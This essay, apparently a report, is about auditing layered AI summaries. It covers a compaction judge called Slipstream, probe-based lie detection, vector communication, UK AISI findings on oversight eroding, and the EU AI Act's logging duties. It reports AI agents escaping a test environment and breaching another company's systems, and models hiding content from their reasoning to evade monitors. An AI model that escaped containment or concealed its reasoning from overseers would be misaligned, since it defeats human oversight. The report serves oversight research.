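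The judge scores each summary out of 10. If the score is 7 or more, the summary replaces the old history, and the agent also keeps its latest steps. If the score is lower, the agent pauses briefly while the system repairs the specific fault. The judge rejected 1.0 to 3.5% of the summaries in web research and 5.4 to 8.5% in coding.

The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly. Each range covers three settings for how long the history could grow before compaction.

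| Agent model | Task | Ordinary compaction | Slipstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Coding | 20.4–23.4% | 29.2–30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Web research | 52.7–55.3% | 57.3–58.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Coding | 29.6–38.0% | 35.8–40.6% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Web research | 46.7–52.0% | 48.7–53.3% |

Slipstream did better in all twelve comparisons, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points, and finished tasks 11 to 40% faster because the agent rarely had to wait. The higher accuracy came from the check. In coding tests with the smaller agent, a version that let the agent keep working but accepted every summary kept most of the time savings but scored about the same as ordinary compaction. Judge models with only 2 and 3 billion parameters preserved most of the improvement.

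Slipstream can catch only errors that affect the agent's next few steps. Chen and colleagues measured how soon a faulty summary first changed the agent's behavior. In web research, this happened at the first step in 97% of cases and by the second in all of them. In coding, it happened at the first step in 60% of cases and by the third in 88%. But if a summary omits a ban on emailing outsiders, the omission may not change the agent's behavior until a hundred steps later. Slipstream is therefore better suited to protecting work in progress than prohibitions. The experiments also used small models that compacted their histories at 4,000 to 64,000 tokens, so the improvement may be different for leading agents with much longer histories.

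A similar comparison could work for a monitoring system. For a small sample of accounts, the operator could give the upper model the original interactions as well as the summaries, and compare its report with the usual one. If the two reports repeatedly differ in the same way, the first level is probably leaving out something the upper model would have used.

### Access, data and computing power

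Tracing a summary requires access to the records, and companies often limit what outsiders see. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

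The study, published in November, measured how far other resources can make up for limited access. The researchers trained probes to act as auditors and varied three things. *Access* ranged from the model's output alone, through the raw scores or probabilities behind it, to the activations in more and more of its layers. *Data* was the number of queries or transcripts, and *compute* was the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times on three tasks:

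- estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups on average
- detecting when a developer has answered a query with the model's response to a different input
- detecting lies by four large language models

They scored the first task by average error and the other two by *AUROC*, the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

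| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Swapped answers | AUROC rises by about 0.19 | Little gain beyond 100 queries | Little gain beyond the smallest probes |
| Lies | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the last hidden layer, then by at most 0.01 per layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with the most data |

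The second task is the closest to auditing a layered summary. A shift report made from another night's readings could look normal, just as the swapped answers did. Probes given only the model's final answer stayed at about 0.50 however much data or compute they had, because a plausible answer doesn't show which input produced it. A reader who has only the top summary faces much the same problem.

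For detecting lies, transcripts and access to hidden layers were partly interchangeable. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and the activations from one layer. A company that refuses access could therefore make up much of the difference, though on average not all of it, by providing far more transcripts.

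The probes did much worse on new kinds of lies. They were trained on lies that the prompt told the model to tell, and those with the most data and full access averaged 0.99 on that kind but 0.67 on others. When a model changed its answer because the user had stated a harmful intent, the probes for two of the models were no better than guessing. More training data often made performance on new lies slightly worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. An auditor who has tested a method on planted errors should expect it to work less well on errors that arise in other ways.

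None of the three tasks involved summaries, and the first two used small classifiers with five input numbers, so a regulator can't use the figures to determine how much access an auditor of summaries needs. But an operator with complete records could run the same kind of experiment on summaries by planting known errors and omissions, then comparing auditors who get only the top summary with auditors who also get the links, the intermediate outputs or the original signals.

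### Which steps fail with vectors

When a level passes latent vectors, the operator can still do the first two steps of the audit, which are to store the vectors and record which model made them. Recording the model matters even more than with text. A vector has meaning only for the models that have learned to use it, so a probe built for one version of a model may fail on the next.

A source link can lead to a vector, but an auditor who opens it sees only numbers. If each vector comes from a single hour of readings, the link can lead directly to those readings instead. The auditor can then compare the shift report with the sensor log to find invented claims and omissions. If a vector combines thousands of signals, a link to all of them doesn't help the auditor decide which to read.

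Locating the fault is also much harder with vectors than with text. Suppose the report leaves out the drop in coolant flow. An auditor working with text can check whether the hourly note mentions the drop. If the first level produces vectors instead, the auditor needs a probe to find out whether it passed the fact on, and then has to alter or swap the vector to test whether the second level used it. An NLA may suggest what to look for, but it confabulates, and probes cover only facts somebody thought to test for.

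An auditor therefore needs to know which levels use vectors. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in vectors, store shared memories as vectors, or receive parts of each other's KV caches.

### How oversight may weaken

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), concluded from 25 expert interviews and a literature review that current oversight methods depend on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode. It identified more than twenty ways this could happen, including a change in how systems handle memory. Current systems store memories and exchange messages as readable text, but future ones might store them as vectors, or keep adjusting the model itself between sessions.

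The experts disagreed about how likely some of these changes are. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists as one open dispute whether models that reason in hidden internal states will replace those that reason in text. It adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked. In a post about the report, Taylor recommends that developers preserve text-based reasoning and memory where they can, and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce worrying behavior. Those logs would also supply much of what the first two steps of an audit require.

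A December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), was more pessimistic. It tested new models before their release and found many of the properties weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One test measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. For earlier models the figure was at most about 6 minutes.

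Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models leave content out without being told to. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied the same two abilities in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve, but describe both abilities as imperfect measures of how hard it is to monitor.

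Despite these results, an auditor can still compare a written note with the sensor log, however the model arrived at the note. But the model's written reasoning becomes less informative, so it will be harder to learn why the model left something out. Slipstream could also work less well, because its judge relies partly on the agent's written reasoning to determine which facts the agent is using.

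### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 12 to 14 of the EU AI Act set duties on records, transparency and human oversight for *high-risk* systems, but they don't apply yet. These systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the starting date for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas calls this the amendment's most important practical change in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

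Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article lists specific contents, such as the time of each use and the input that led to a match, only for remote biometric identification.

Article 13 requires that organizations using the system be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where relevant, explain how to collect and interpret the logs. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

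Many layered summarizers will fall outside these rules. A system that summarizes an ordinary factory's shift reports probably isn't high-risk, and neither is Anthropic's monitoring of its own users. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, but not if they profile people. A system that condenses job applicants' records and ranks the applicants for a recruiter would probably be covered.

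None of the three articles mentions intermediate outputs. Suppose the recruiter's system writes a note on each document, merges the notes into a profile and ranks the profiles. The provider might argue that a log of the documents, the rankings and the times of use is enough. An applicant who lost a job because of a false note could reply that Article 12 is partly meant to help identify where a risk arose, and that nobody can do so without the notes. The applicant's argument seems stronger when the notes are the only way to explain an error, but the articles' wording doesn't settle the question.

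Requiring providers to keep intermediate outputs would not make those outputs readable. If the first level passed on vectors, the provider could store every one and the recruiter would still have nothing to check. Article 13 might not help, because it is about interpreting the system's output, which here is the ranking.
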